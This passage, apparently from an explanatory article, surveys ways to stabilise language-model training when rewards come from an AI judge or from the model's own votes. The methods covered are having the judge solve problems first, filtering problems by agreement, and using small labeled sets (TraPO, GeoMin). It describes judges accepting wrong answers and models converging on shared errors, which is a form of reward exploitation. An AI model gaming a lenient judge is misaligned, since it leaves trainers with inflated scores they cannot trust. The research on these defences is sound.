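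Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it is judging. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the rate stayed at zero when Zhou used the judge as the training reward. Just telling the judge to solve the problem again had left the rate at 71.9%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems on its own, but it would be less reliable on problems it couldn't solve.

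Designers can also choose the training problems more carefully. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the one-third of their problems where the model's attempts agreed most, and training stayed stable for three passes through the data. Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across the batch. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but another shared error replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

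Occasional outside checks are a more direct safeguard. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to show when to stop training. Labels can also guide the training itself. *TraPO* (2025) uses problems with known answers to decide how much to trust the model's votes on the rest, and with 10% of the labels it performs nearly as well as full supervision. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses labeled problems to learn how correct and incorrect attempts differ inside the model. With 10% of the labels, it did better than training with all of them.
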